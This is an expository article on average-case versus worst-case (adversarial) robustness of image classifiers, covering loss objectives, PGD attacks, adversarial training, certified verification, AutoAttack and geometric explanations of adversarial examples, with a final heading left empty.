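# Average-case and worst-case robustness of neural networks, and the criteria between them

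## Two ways to score a network under disturbed inputs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training fits to examples. Many networks are classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph and return one label from a fixed list. Robustness is the degree to which those labels stay correct when the input changes slightly. The change may come from sensor noise, fog or file compression, or from a person who wants the network to fail. Interest in the subject grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier give the wrong label.

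There are two common ways to score robustness. Average-case robustness is the expected error when the input is changed at random. Worst-case robustness, also called adversarial robustness, is the error under the most harmful change that the test allows. The two scores can differ greatly for the same network. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier in the ordinary way and measured 94.38% accuracy on unchanged test images. Accuracy was 91.31% under random changes and 1.25% under changes of the same maximum size found by an attack algorithm.

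### The ingredients

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Let $x$ be a photograph of a cat from this collection and $y$ its correct label. The image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The classifier $h$ computes a probability for each class and returns the class with the highest one.

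A loss function $\ell$ turns the network's output into a penalty. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the correct class is "cat", the loss is about 0.1 when the network gives "cat" 90%, about 1 at 37%, and about 8 at 0.03%. The label may still be right at 37%, since that can be the highest of ten probabilities. A cruder alternative, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

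The perturbation set $\Delta$ contains the changes that the test allows. A common one for CIFAR-10 contains every change $\delta$ that moves each of the image's 3,072 numbers up or down by at most 8 steps, written as 8/255. A person would barely see the difference. Even with only whole steps, this set gives up to $17^{3072}$ altered versions of the cat image, a number with 3,780 digits. Much of the subject's difficulty comes from the impossibility of trying them all.

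Finally, the average-case score, unlike the worst-case score, needs a perturbation distribution $\mathfrak{r}$, which specifies how likely each change is. Robey and colleagues used the uniform distribution, under which every change in the set is equally likely, more for mathematical convenience than to model a real camera. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) instead uses a distribution that represents how often corruptions occur in the real world. Its benchmark applies 15 types of corruption, including snow, motion blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity.

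### The two objectives

Write $L(\delta)$ for $\ell(h(x+\delta),y)$, the loss on one image after the change $\delta$. The average-case objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}\,L(\delta)\,\big]$$

and the worst-case objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,L(\delta)\,\big].$$

For a single image, the inner part of the first formula is the mean loss over random changes, and the inner part of the second is the largest loss anywhere in the set. Both formulas then average over images (the outer $\mathbb{E}$).

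Worst-case accuracy is still an average over inputs. A network with 90% worst-case accuracy fails on one image in ten, and the figure doesn't measure how badly. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) likewise call standard robustness evaluation an average-case measurement over the data. To study weak inputs, they deliberately mislabelled a few training images that probably lay near the border between two classes. After training, they tried to push each image back to its true label with a change of at most 8/255. On one adversarially trained network (trained on attacked images), this worked for 91.10% of the mislabelled images that the network had learned, while an attack on ordinary images succeeded 36.82% of the time. Mislabelled images are unusual, so the 91% doesn't estimate how often networks fail in use, but it does show how far a selected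 group of inputs can be from the average.

The order of the operations matters too. Hendrycks and Dietterich write adversarial robustness with the minimum over changes outside the average over images:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Taken literally, this formula requires an attacker to find one change that works on all images at once, which is much harder than finding a separate change for each. Suppose every image has some change that makes the network misclassify it, but no single change works on more than a handful of images. This formula would then give a score near 100%, while the version with the maximum inside, which picks the change separately for each image, would give zero. From here on, "worst-case" always means that second version.

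With the 0–1 loss, the average-case objective is the failure probability (the chance, averaged over inputs, that a random change makes the network misclassify the input), and the worst-case objective is the share of inputs for which at least one change causes a misclassification. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, compares the two views and defines probabilistic robustness as one minus the failure probability.

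### One input with 10,000 changes

A toy case makes the difference concrete. Suppose that one input has exactly 10,000 possible changes, all equally likely:

| Number of changes | Loss on each | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 0.1 | correct |
| 90 | 1 | correct |
| 10 | 8 | wrong |

The mean loss is $(9{,}900\times0.1+90\times1+10\times8)/10{,}000=0.116$, and the maximum loss is 8. The failure probability is $10/10{,}000=0.001$, so the input's probabilistic robustness is 99.9%, but it fails a worst-case test.

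Suppose that an engineer can improve this network in one of two ways. The first repair reduces the loss on the ten failing changes to 0.1. The mean barely moves, from 0.116 to 0.108, but the maximum falls from 8 to 1 and no errors remain. The second repair cuts the loss on the 9,900 easy changes to zero but leaves the ten failures as they were. The mean drops to 0.017 and the maximum stays at 8. An engineer who looked only at the mean loss would choose the second repair, while one who looked at the failure probability would choose the first. Since the failure probability is also an average, part of the trouble comes from the cross-entropy loss rather than from averaging.

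Unlike the maximum, the mean also depends on how likely each change is. If each of the ten failing changes is made a hundred times as likely as each of the other changes, the failure probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.09 and the mean loss rises to about 0.83, while the maximum stays at 8. An average-case score is therefore only as good as the guess about how likely each change is. A worst-case score doesn't need that guess, but someone still has to decide which changes belong in the set.

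Real networks show the same pattern. *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) reports both losses for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly less than 8/255. The mean loss over random changes was 0.453, and the loss under attack was 18.142, forty times as high. On a single image, a loss of 18 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of about one in 66 million. An adversarially trained network had a higher mean loss over random changes, 0.733, but a far lower loss under attack, 1.411.

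### Clean, adversarial and certified accuracy

Published results mostly come as accuracies, and three kinds recur.

Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the network labels correctly. One runs the test set and counts.

Adversarial accuracy, or robust accuracy, is the share of images that the network still labels correctly under the strongest attack the evaluators tried. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with popularizing the term for accuracy under an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at or near the original image and computes the direction in which small pixel changes raise the loss fastest. It takes a step in that direction, moves the result back into the perturbation set if necessary, and repeats. An image counts as a failure if the network mislabels any altered version of it.

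Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every change in the set. A program called a verifier computes bounds on the network's outputs that hold for all of these changes. An image is certified if the bounds guarantee that the correct class scores higher than every other class.

The number one would really like is the true worst-case accuracy, and neither method gives it directly. An attack that finds a failure has settled the matter for that image. An attack that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. In the toy case, a search that gets stuck among the 90 changes with loss 1 never meets the ten that fail, and the input goes down as robust. So adversarial accuracy can overstate robustness. Proofs err the other way. A verifier usually works with an approximation that covers more outputs than the network can actually produce.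 If a wrong class wins somewhere in that surplus, the verifier cannot certify the image, even though no real change would cause an error. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the relation for the loss on one input as a pair of inequalities:

$$\text{loss an attack finds}\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\ \le\ \text{limit from a proof}.$$

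*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) describes the share of inputs certified as robust as a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and its accuracy under attack as an upper bound. In one example, a network that reads handwritten digits had a true robust accuracy of at most 48%. A relatively precise verifier certified 22% of the inputs. Running a verifier that needs less computation first, then the precise one on the inputs still uncertified, raised the certified share to 36%. The network did not change, so the 14-point gain came entirely from better verification.

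Attacks can also miss adversarial inputs that exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe one way PGD fails. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the network's class scores by a constant does not change its labels, but on one published defence it restored the gradient and showed that PGD had overestimated the network's robustness. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four different attacks that needs no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases the score was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

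AutoAttack has since become the standard test, but *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still lists misleading gradients as an open issue. It cites cases where evaluators computed the gradients wrongly for defences that clean up the image with a generative model.

The table collects some of these figures, all for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. The first two rows use the PGD attack and the last two use AutoAttack, and the architectures differ, so only rows from the same source are comparable.

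| Training | Source | Clean | Random changes | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Robey and colleagues | 94.38 | 91.31 | 1.25 | – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | Robey and colleagues | 84.38 | 84.15 | 47.07 | – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | Melis and colleagues | 73.55 | – | 41.99 | about 0 |
| Designed for proofs | Melis and colleagues | 53.69 | – | 36.69 | 35.84 |

The last two rows show that the true worst-case accuracy of the network designed for proofs is between 35.84%, the verifier's lower bound, and 36.69%, the attack's upper bound. For the adversarially trained network, it could be almost anything up to 41.99%. The "about 0" is a rough figure, because Melis and colleagues stopped after the verifier failed to prove any of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds. The adversarially trained network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody has shown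 that it is.

An attack result and a proof are also refuted in different ways. Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample inside the certified region disproves a certificate. An adversarial accuracy of 42% already means that 58% of the images fail, so one more counterexample can't disprove it. Showing that the figure is too high requires running a stronger attack over the whole test set.

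*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks, published from 2018 to 2024, from a public leaderboard. Their mean accuracy was 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The most robust network reached 93.6% and 75.28%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the test images under attack.

### Who wants which score

People who expect an adversary want the worst-case score, since an attacker will use the ten bad changes and ignore the other 9,990. When weather, cheap lenses or poor connections degrade the inputs instead, people mostly want to know how often the network fails, and they may tolerate a one-in-a-thousand failure rate. Rice and colleagues report complaints that the worst-case score focuses "too much" on the worst case and that the average is "not robust enough". They say people probably want something in between.

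The search for a middle ground is older than most of the work above. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) noted that classifiers that withstand random noise fairly well fail under worst-case changes, and analysed "semi-random" noise that spans the two. Later proposals keep the random changes but combine the losses differently. A quantile loss ignores a small share of the worst changes, the conditional value at risk averages over only that share, and a power mean gives large losses extra weight. In the toy case, each of these determines how much ten bad changes in 10,000 count.

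## Why random tests miss failures that lie close by

A random change can move an image a long way without bringing it much closer to a wrong label. This geometric effect occurs even in the simplest case, where the classifier's decision boundary (the surface where the label switches) is flat.

### A flat boundary

A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1 is a point $x$ in a space of $d=3{,}072$ dimensions, one for each value. Suppose the boundary lies at distance $r$ from $x$, and let $v$ be the unit vector pointing from $x$ to the nearest point on the boundary. A change $\delta$ causes an error exactly when it moves the image farther than $r$ along $v$, that is, when $v\cdot\delta>r$, so movement at right angles to $v$ makes no difference.

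Now add Gaussian noise, which shifts each number independently by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The movement along $v$ is a weighted sum of these shifts. A sum of independent normal variables is itself normal, and this one has variance $\sigma^2(v_1^2+\dots+v_d^2)=\sigma^2$, because $v$ has length 1. The error rate is therefore

$$\mu=\mathbb{P}(v\cdot\delta>r)=\Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

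where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The dimension has dropped out. It comes back in the length of the noise, whose square is a sum of $d$ terms that each average $\sigma^2$. The typical length is thus $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which for $\sigma=0.1$ is 5.54.

Solving the formula for the distance gives $r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | Noise length divided by that distance |
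|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.128 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.233 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.309 | 18 |
| one in a million | 0.475 | 12 |
| one in a billion | 0.600 | 9 |

At a 1% error rate, the boundary is 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, only doubles the distance to the boundary. The error rate would have to fall to about one in $10^{669}$ for the boundary to be as far away as a typical noisy copy, at a distance of 5.54.

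An attacker needs only the direction $v$, which the network's gradient provides. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proved that when the boundary is flat, the gradient of the loss points exactly along the shortest path across it. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) says that adversarial changes are fairly easy to compute but rarely arise by chance unless they are large.

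The same reasoning covers the set from the previous section, in which each number moves by at most 8/255. Uniform noise isn't Gaussian, but a weighted sum of thousands of independent shifts is close to normal. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses this fact. Under uniform noise, the movement along $v$ has a standard deviation of $(8/255)/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.018. An attacker who moves every number the full 8/255 in the direction that increases movement along $v$ travels $8/255$ times the sum of the $|v_i|$. If the entries of $v$ are spread like normal draws, that distance is about 1.4, or 77 times the standard deviation under uniform noise. About two random changes in 100 million would cross a boundary at distance 0.1, while the attacker could move fourteen times that distance.

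### How flat real networks are

The boundaries of neural networks are curved, but Fawzi and colleagues showed in 2016 that the formula still holds if the curvature is small enough. A change in a random direction must then be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the worst-case change to cause an error. They also showed that an attacker who can only search a random subspace of $m$ dimensions needs a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the worst-case one. If the subspace has 1% as many dimensions as the full space, the attacker needs a change only about ten times as long, which may still be invisible on a large photograph.

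They checked this on four image classifiers with 1,000 samples each. The average length of the smallest successful change never exceeded the prediction by more than 10%, even with $m=d/100$. These measurements don't cover single random directions, but Franceschi (2018) derived the same $\sqrt{d}$ scaling for full random noise in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* and found that it accurately predicted the behaviour of deep networks.

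Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested how the error rate in noise relates to the distance to the nearest error. For each test image, they found the noise level $\sigma$ at which the network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. If the decision boundary were flat, that error would be at distance $2.33\sigma$. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the distance was close to this prediction for most images. In one example, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at $\sigma=0.08$. A flat boundary would put the nearest poodle error at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that could end in any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so the nearest error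 need not have the same label as the one found with noise.

Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples should not surprise anyone who knows how often networks fail in noise. They also used a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, to show that if a share $\mu$ of an image's noisy copies (less than half) are errors, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the region where the network fails. A flat boundary puts errors as far away as the theorem allows, and the five networks they measured were already close to that limit. But the theorem is about noisy copies, and the clean image could in principle be farther from any error than they are.

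If errors in noise and nearby errors go together, training against attacks should also reduce errors in noise. The CIFAR-10 figures from Robey and colleagues in the previous section fit this. Random changes lowered the ordinarily trained network's accuracy by 3.07 points and the adversarially trained network's by only 0.23. Ford and colleagues found the same tendency under Gaussian noise. They also found that several published defences, which other researchers had already broken, gave no improvement in noise, so a quick noise test would have given reason to doubt them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, however, an adversarially trained network resisted small attacks better but did no better in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this exception to a boundary that is far from flat.

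Sutton and colleagues later ran the comparison in the other direction, starting with images on which an attack had succeeded. They measured the length of the smallest successful change, then drew 2,000 random changes of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that length and checked whether any caused an error. For the first three collections in the table, each network only had to tell two classes apart.

| Test images | Attack succeeds (%) | Any of 2,000 random changes succeeds, up to 2× (%) | up to 5× (%) | up to 10× (%) |
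|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96 | 0.17 | 2.57 | 40.57 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.01 | 0.09 | 13.35 | 57.43 |
| German traffic signs | 77.00 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 36.07 |
| ImageNet (ResNet50 network) | 94.2 | – | – | 2.5 |

The random columns give shares of the attackable images. More than 99% of these images would have passed a test of 2,000 random changes, each up to twice as long as a change known to make the network fail.

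These rates are low, but all except one are far higher than a flat boundary would predict. Sutton and colleagues prove that, with a flat boundary, a random change of up to ten times the attack's length has at most a $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac1{100})^{d/2}$ chance of causing an error. For CIFAR-10 that is one in ten million, so 2,000 draws should have exposed an error on at most about one image in 5,000, but they did so on 41%. Either the boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack often missed the nearest error. On CIFAR-10, a modest miss could explain the result. If the boundary were flat and the nearest error lay at 60% of the distance the attack found, 2,000 draws would expose an error on more than half of the images. For the ImageNet images that random changes did flip, the nearest error would have to lie at less than a tenth of that distance, so curvature probably plays a part there. The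 exception is Fashion-MNIST at ten times the attack's length. Its images have only 784 dimensions, so with a flat boundary 2,000 draws would expose an error on about 99% of them. The actual figure was 57%, which suggests that the boundary bends away from many of these images.

Han and colleagues tested the effect of curvature more directly. They extended the formula to many classes, used the network's gradient at each image to place flat boundaries around that image, and compared the predicted failure rate with the rate over 10,000 noisy copies. On a CIFAR-10 network, the two rates agreed well at low noise but diverged as the noise grew. For networks trained to have small gradients, they agreed up to higher noise levels. Treating the boundaries as flat therefore works well close to an image but gets less accurate with distance, and people often test with noise well beyond the range where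 it holds.

The difference between random and worst-case results also depends on the margin between classes. Sutton and colleagues built a model in which, when the two classes touch, random noise causes errors at a steady rate however high the dimension. Once any fixed gap separates the classes, that rate falls exponentially as the dimension grows. A small margin is therefore enough to make random tests miss failures that an attacker can still find almost as easily.

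### Concentration of measure

One proposal is that accurate networks have boundaries so close to ordinary images because the geometry of high-dimensional space makes this hard to avoid. On a high-dimensional sphere, a region that covers even a small share of the surface is close to almost every point on the sphere, an effect called concentration of measure.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network had two hidden layers and was trained on 50 million random points. It made no errors on 20 million more. They then ran an attack that had to stay on the correct sphere, and it found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. The closest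 two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

They also proved that if a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{d}$. At a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, that is about 0.10. Three quite different architectures, trained 60 times in all on data sets of various sizes, came close to this limit whenever their error rate was high enough to measure. So a classifier on the spheres can become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

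One of the three was a simple network that can represent a perfect solution. Trained on unlimited data, it found one and had no adversarial examples. Trained on a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range, and an attack could exploit them. Gilmer and colleagues also started this network at a solution with no errors and continued training it on the average loss. The average loss fell further, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again. Training on the average kept improving the easy cases while making the rare ones worse, as in the previous section's example of the engineer with two repairs.

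*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier for the spheres that resists attack, so robustness is possible on this data. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about $\sqrt2$ apart, and points on the outer sphere are farther from each other. A rule that links all points closer than a threshold slightly above $\sqrt2$ therefore connects the inner points to each other and leaves the outer points isolated, and a small change to a point doesn't affect its links. But standard networks have great difficulty learning a classifier this robust when the dimension is large.

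Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and the evidence that concentration explains their adversarial examples is much weaker. Gilmer and colleagues tested this explanation on MNIST. They constructed an imaginary region that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so an error region could be about five times as far away given the geometry of the digits. The digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest, and errors placed along a direction with little variation can be both rare and close. A second imaginary region held only 0.01% of the digits and had an average distance of 0.084.

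Adversarial training is further evidence against the simple version, in which the clean error rate alone sets the distance to the nearest error. In Robey and colleagues' experiment, it nearly tripled the clean error rate but made the network much harder to attack. Ford and colleagues avoid this objection by tying the distance to the error rate in noise instead. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook, concludes that concentration alone likely doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

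Results also differ on where the errors lie. On the spheres, the attack found them among valid data points. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial visual task whose correct answers were known exactly. Restricting the attack to valid images, as on the spheres, removed 90% of the adversarial errors. The rest tended to lie near the true border between classes, where a person would also hesitate. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the failures on this task were in directions in which the data never vary, so the network had no examples to learn from there.

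### Features that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation based on the data rather than the dimension. As Elimadi (2026) summarizes it in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, images contain patterns that predict the label but that a small change can destroy or reverse. People don't use these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy rewards their use.

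On this view, an attacker creates an adversarial example by editing evidence that the network was right to rely on. Robust training should then lower clean accuracy, because it makes the network give up useful information. The simple concentration account predicts that clean accuracy should rise, because on that account a network can become more robust only by making fewer errors. In Robey and colleagues' figures, clean accuracy fell by ten points, which favours the features account, although a fall in accuracy can have other causes. The features account is compatible with the flat-boundary geometry. It helps explain why the boundary is close in certain directions, and the geometry explains why random noise almost never points in those directions.

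Later research examined how a network stores such features. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Changing one feature then disturbs others, and an attacker can make many small disturbances add up. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, experimented on toy models and a standard image network and concluded that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives evidence that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and presents this explanation as a complement to the older ones.

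Elimadi tried to connect the two ideas with a toy model that had to compress 100 input features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Thirty features were strong, and the other seventy, which stood for the fragile patterns, were 30 times weaker. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly those seventy at every setting tried, while ordinary training in some settings dropped none. This match is less informative than it looks, because an attack had a length of roughly 1 and a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so the attack could overwhelm any of them. Keeping them would therefore do little to reduce the squared error that the model was trained to minimize. The experiment also has no class labels, so it can't show that the dropped features were useful for classification.

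### Thin pockets or vast regions

Robey and colleagues motivate their quantile criterion with a different explanation, that low-dimensional regions of small volume cause most adversarial examples. A criterion that ignores a small share of the changes can ignore those regions. This explanation combines low dimension with small volume, but failures can take up a small share of the noise without lying in a thin region. When the boundary is flat, the failing region is everything beyond it, which is half of the whole space, yet that region may contain only one noisy copy in a million.

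Adding a little random noise to an attacked image can help distinguish the two possibilities. If the image sits in a thin pocket, the noise should move it out and restore the right label. If it lies beyond a flat boundary, noise should rarely help. With $\sigma=0.1$, an image 0.233 past a flat boundary keeps its wrong label in 99% of noisy copies. Sutton and colleagues likewise conclude from their theory that random noise is very unlikely to repair an attacked image. Ford and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through a clean image, an error from noise and an error from PGD. In the slices they describe in detail, both errors lay in one connected region that looked like a half-space, though other slices were more complicated. Fawzi and colleagues cite earlier work that also found adversarial examples in dense regions instead of at isolated points. The evidence therefore supports the claim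 that errors make up a small share of the noise much better than the claim that they lie in thin pockets, and the quantile criterion requires only the first claim.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. By one measure, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, while the real photographs of a class extend in only about 10 to 20. A network's "cat" region therefore fills so much of the space that every picture of a dog is close to it. If this explanation is right, networks should become more robust as these regions lose dimensions, and Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks.

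The correlation doesn't show whether high dimension causes the closeness or results from it. To sample a class region, Salvatore and colleagues started from pure noise images and changed each one step by step until the network was confident. Uniform noise has a dimension of 3,072 by the same measure. If every noise image is already close to the "cat" region, a few small steps are enough and the samples keep nearly all the variety of the noise, so the high dimension could be a result of the closeness. In their toy calculation, which treats the region as an ellipsoid, the average squared distance to it drops from about 500 to about 50 as it gains dimensions. That is still a distance of about 7, well beyond the 1.74 that a change of at most 8/255 per pixel can reach. A stronger test would reduce the dimension of a network's class regions directly and check whether the nearest errors move farther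 away.

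## The case for guarding against the worst input

The case for the worst-case score starts from the fact that an attacker searches for a failure instead of waiting for one to turn up by chance. In the previous section's example of a flat boundary at distance 0.1 from a CIFAR-10 image, random testing would need about 50 million tries to find one error. An attacker who knows the gradient can cross the boundary in a single step, because changing every number in the image by 2/255 in the right direction moves the image about 0.35 toward the boundary.

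Making failures rarer gives little protection against an attacker. In the previous section's table, even an error rate of one in a billion leaves the boundary well within their reach. An attacker who finds a failing input can also submit it repeatedly, so a failure that noise would produce once in a billion tries happens every time.

The other argument is that a worst-case statement needs no assumption about how likely each change is. The mean of a set of losses can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when the distribution always picks the worst change. So, for any one image,

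$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\delta)\;=\;\sup_{\mathfrak{r}\text{ on }\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}\,L(\delta).$$

The worst-case loss is the average-case loss under the least favourable distribution on the set. An upper bound on it therefore bounds the average-case loss under every distribution on the set, including ones nobody thought to test. An average-case score applies only to the distribution the tester used, and an attacker can choose another.

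Brau and colleagues trace the systematic study of worst-case changes to security research in which Biggio and colleagues showed that a maliciously altered input could evade a trained classifier. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

### Projected gradient descent

PGD, the attack described briefly in the first section, is the standard way to search. One step is

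$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_\Delta\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\delta_t))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\Delta$ moves a point back into the perturbation set. For a CIFAR-10 image and a limit of 8/255, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start with no change, or with a random change from the set.
2. Run the network forwards to get the loss, then backwards to get 3,072 slopes, one for each number in the image. A positive slope means that raising the number slightly would raise the loss.
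3. Move each number by $\alpha$, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative. The size of the slope doesn't matter, because each number has its own limit and the attacker gains by using all of them.
4. Set any number that is now more than 8/255 from its original value back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the steps run out.

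*Auto-ART* uses 100 steps of 2/255. If a number has already been raised by 7/255, another step up would bring the increase to 9/255, and the projection would reduce it to 8/255. If the slopes never changed, PGD would reach the best possible change four steps from the original image. But the loss surface of a real network is curved, so the slopes change and PGD can get stuck on a local peak. Evaluators therefore often run it several times from different random starts.

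### Training against the attack

Madry and colleagues (2018) turned the attack into a training method. Write $h_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$. Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The procedure alternates between the two parts. It takes a small batch of training images, holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on each image. Then it holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them, using the original correct labels. Each update changes the network slightly, so PGD has to find new changes for the next batch. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes most later defences as building on this method.

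The computation needed for training grows with the number of attack steps, because each step needs its own forward and backward pass. Training with ten steps takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Researchers often use fewer steps on ImageNet, where images are larger. For example, the four networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three steps of PGD per image.

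Adversarial training can fail if too little computation goes into finding the worst-case input. PGD only approximates the maximum, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, training minimizes a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for CIFAR-10 networks trained with a single large step per image. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.58%. With a limit of 8/255, clean accuracy was still 84.89%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. The network had learned to withstand the single-step attack used in training but not stronger ones, so testing with that attack alone could easily have missed the problem.

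### Why AutoAttack became the standard test

Researchers usually choose the attacks that test their own defences, and a weak attack makes a defence look better. Even a reasonable choice of attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. One network in the same 2025 paper scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack removes the choice by fixing the attacks and their settings. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when the loss stops rising. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss built from gaps between class scores. Rescaling all the scores doesn't change this second loss, so it avoids the vanishing gradients described in the first section. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It alters random square patches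 and keeps the changes that help the attack. An image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under all four attacks. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives Square Attack as a reason to trust AutoAttack's results, because a network can't pass just by making its gradients useless.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard from which Bunzel took the 98 CIFAR-10 networks, adopted AutoAttack to find out which of more than 3,000 papers on the subject had produced real progress. Some had not, since four of the published defences on the leaderboard have about 90% clean accuracy but less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack.

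A fixed test has a weakness, since people can design defences that happen to defeat it. The maintainers of RobustBench therefore accept results from adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. These attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardized, so they only complement the fixed test. They have already changed the top of the table. The CIFAR-10 network that Bunzel recorded as the most robust, at 75.28%, used MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a network after adversarial training. An attack that replaced this operation with a smoother one when computing gradients cut the figure to 73.10%, below that of the network MeanSparse was meant to improve.

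Such corrections are rare among the listed networks. For 94 of the 98, the best known attack lowers AutoAttack's figure by less than half a percentage point or not at all. This is only partly reassuring, because many of these networks may never have been tested with a determined adaptive attack. *Auto-ART* cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

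Other critics find AutoAttack too strong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, favours simpler attacks because AutoAttack pushed the accuracy of nearly every undefended network below 10%, leaving little to compare. It also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect. But a detector would help only if attackers could not evade it too, and Brau and colleagues list detectors among the defences that looked effective until someone improved the attack.

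### Current records

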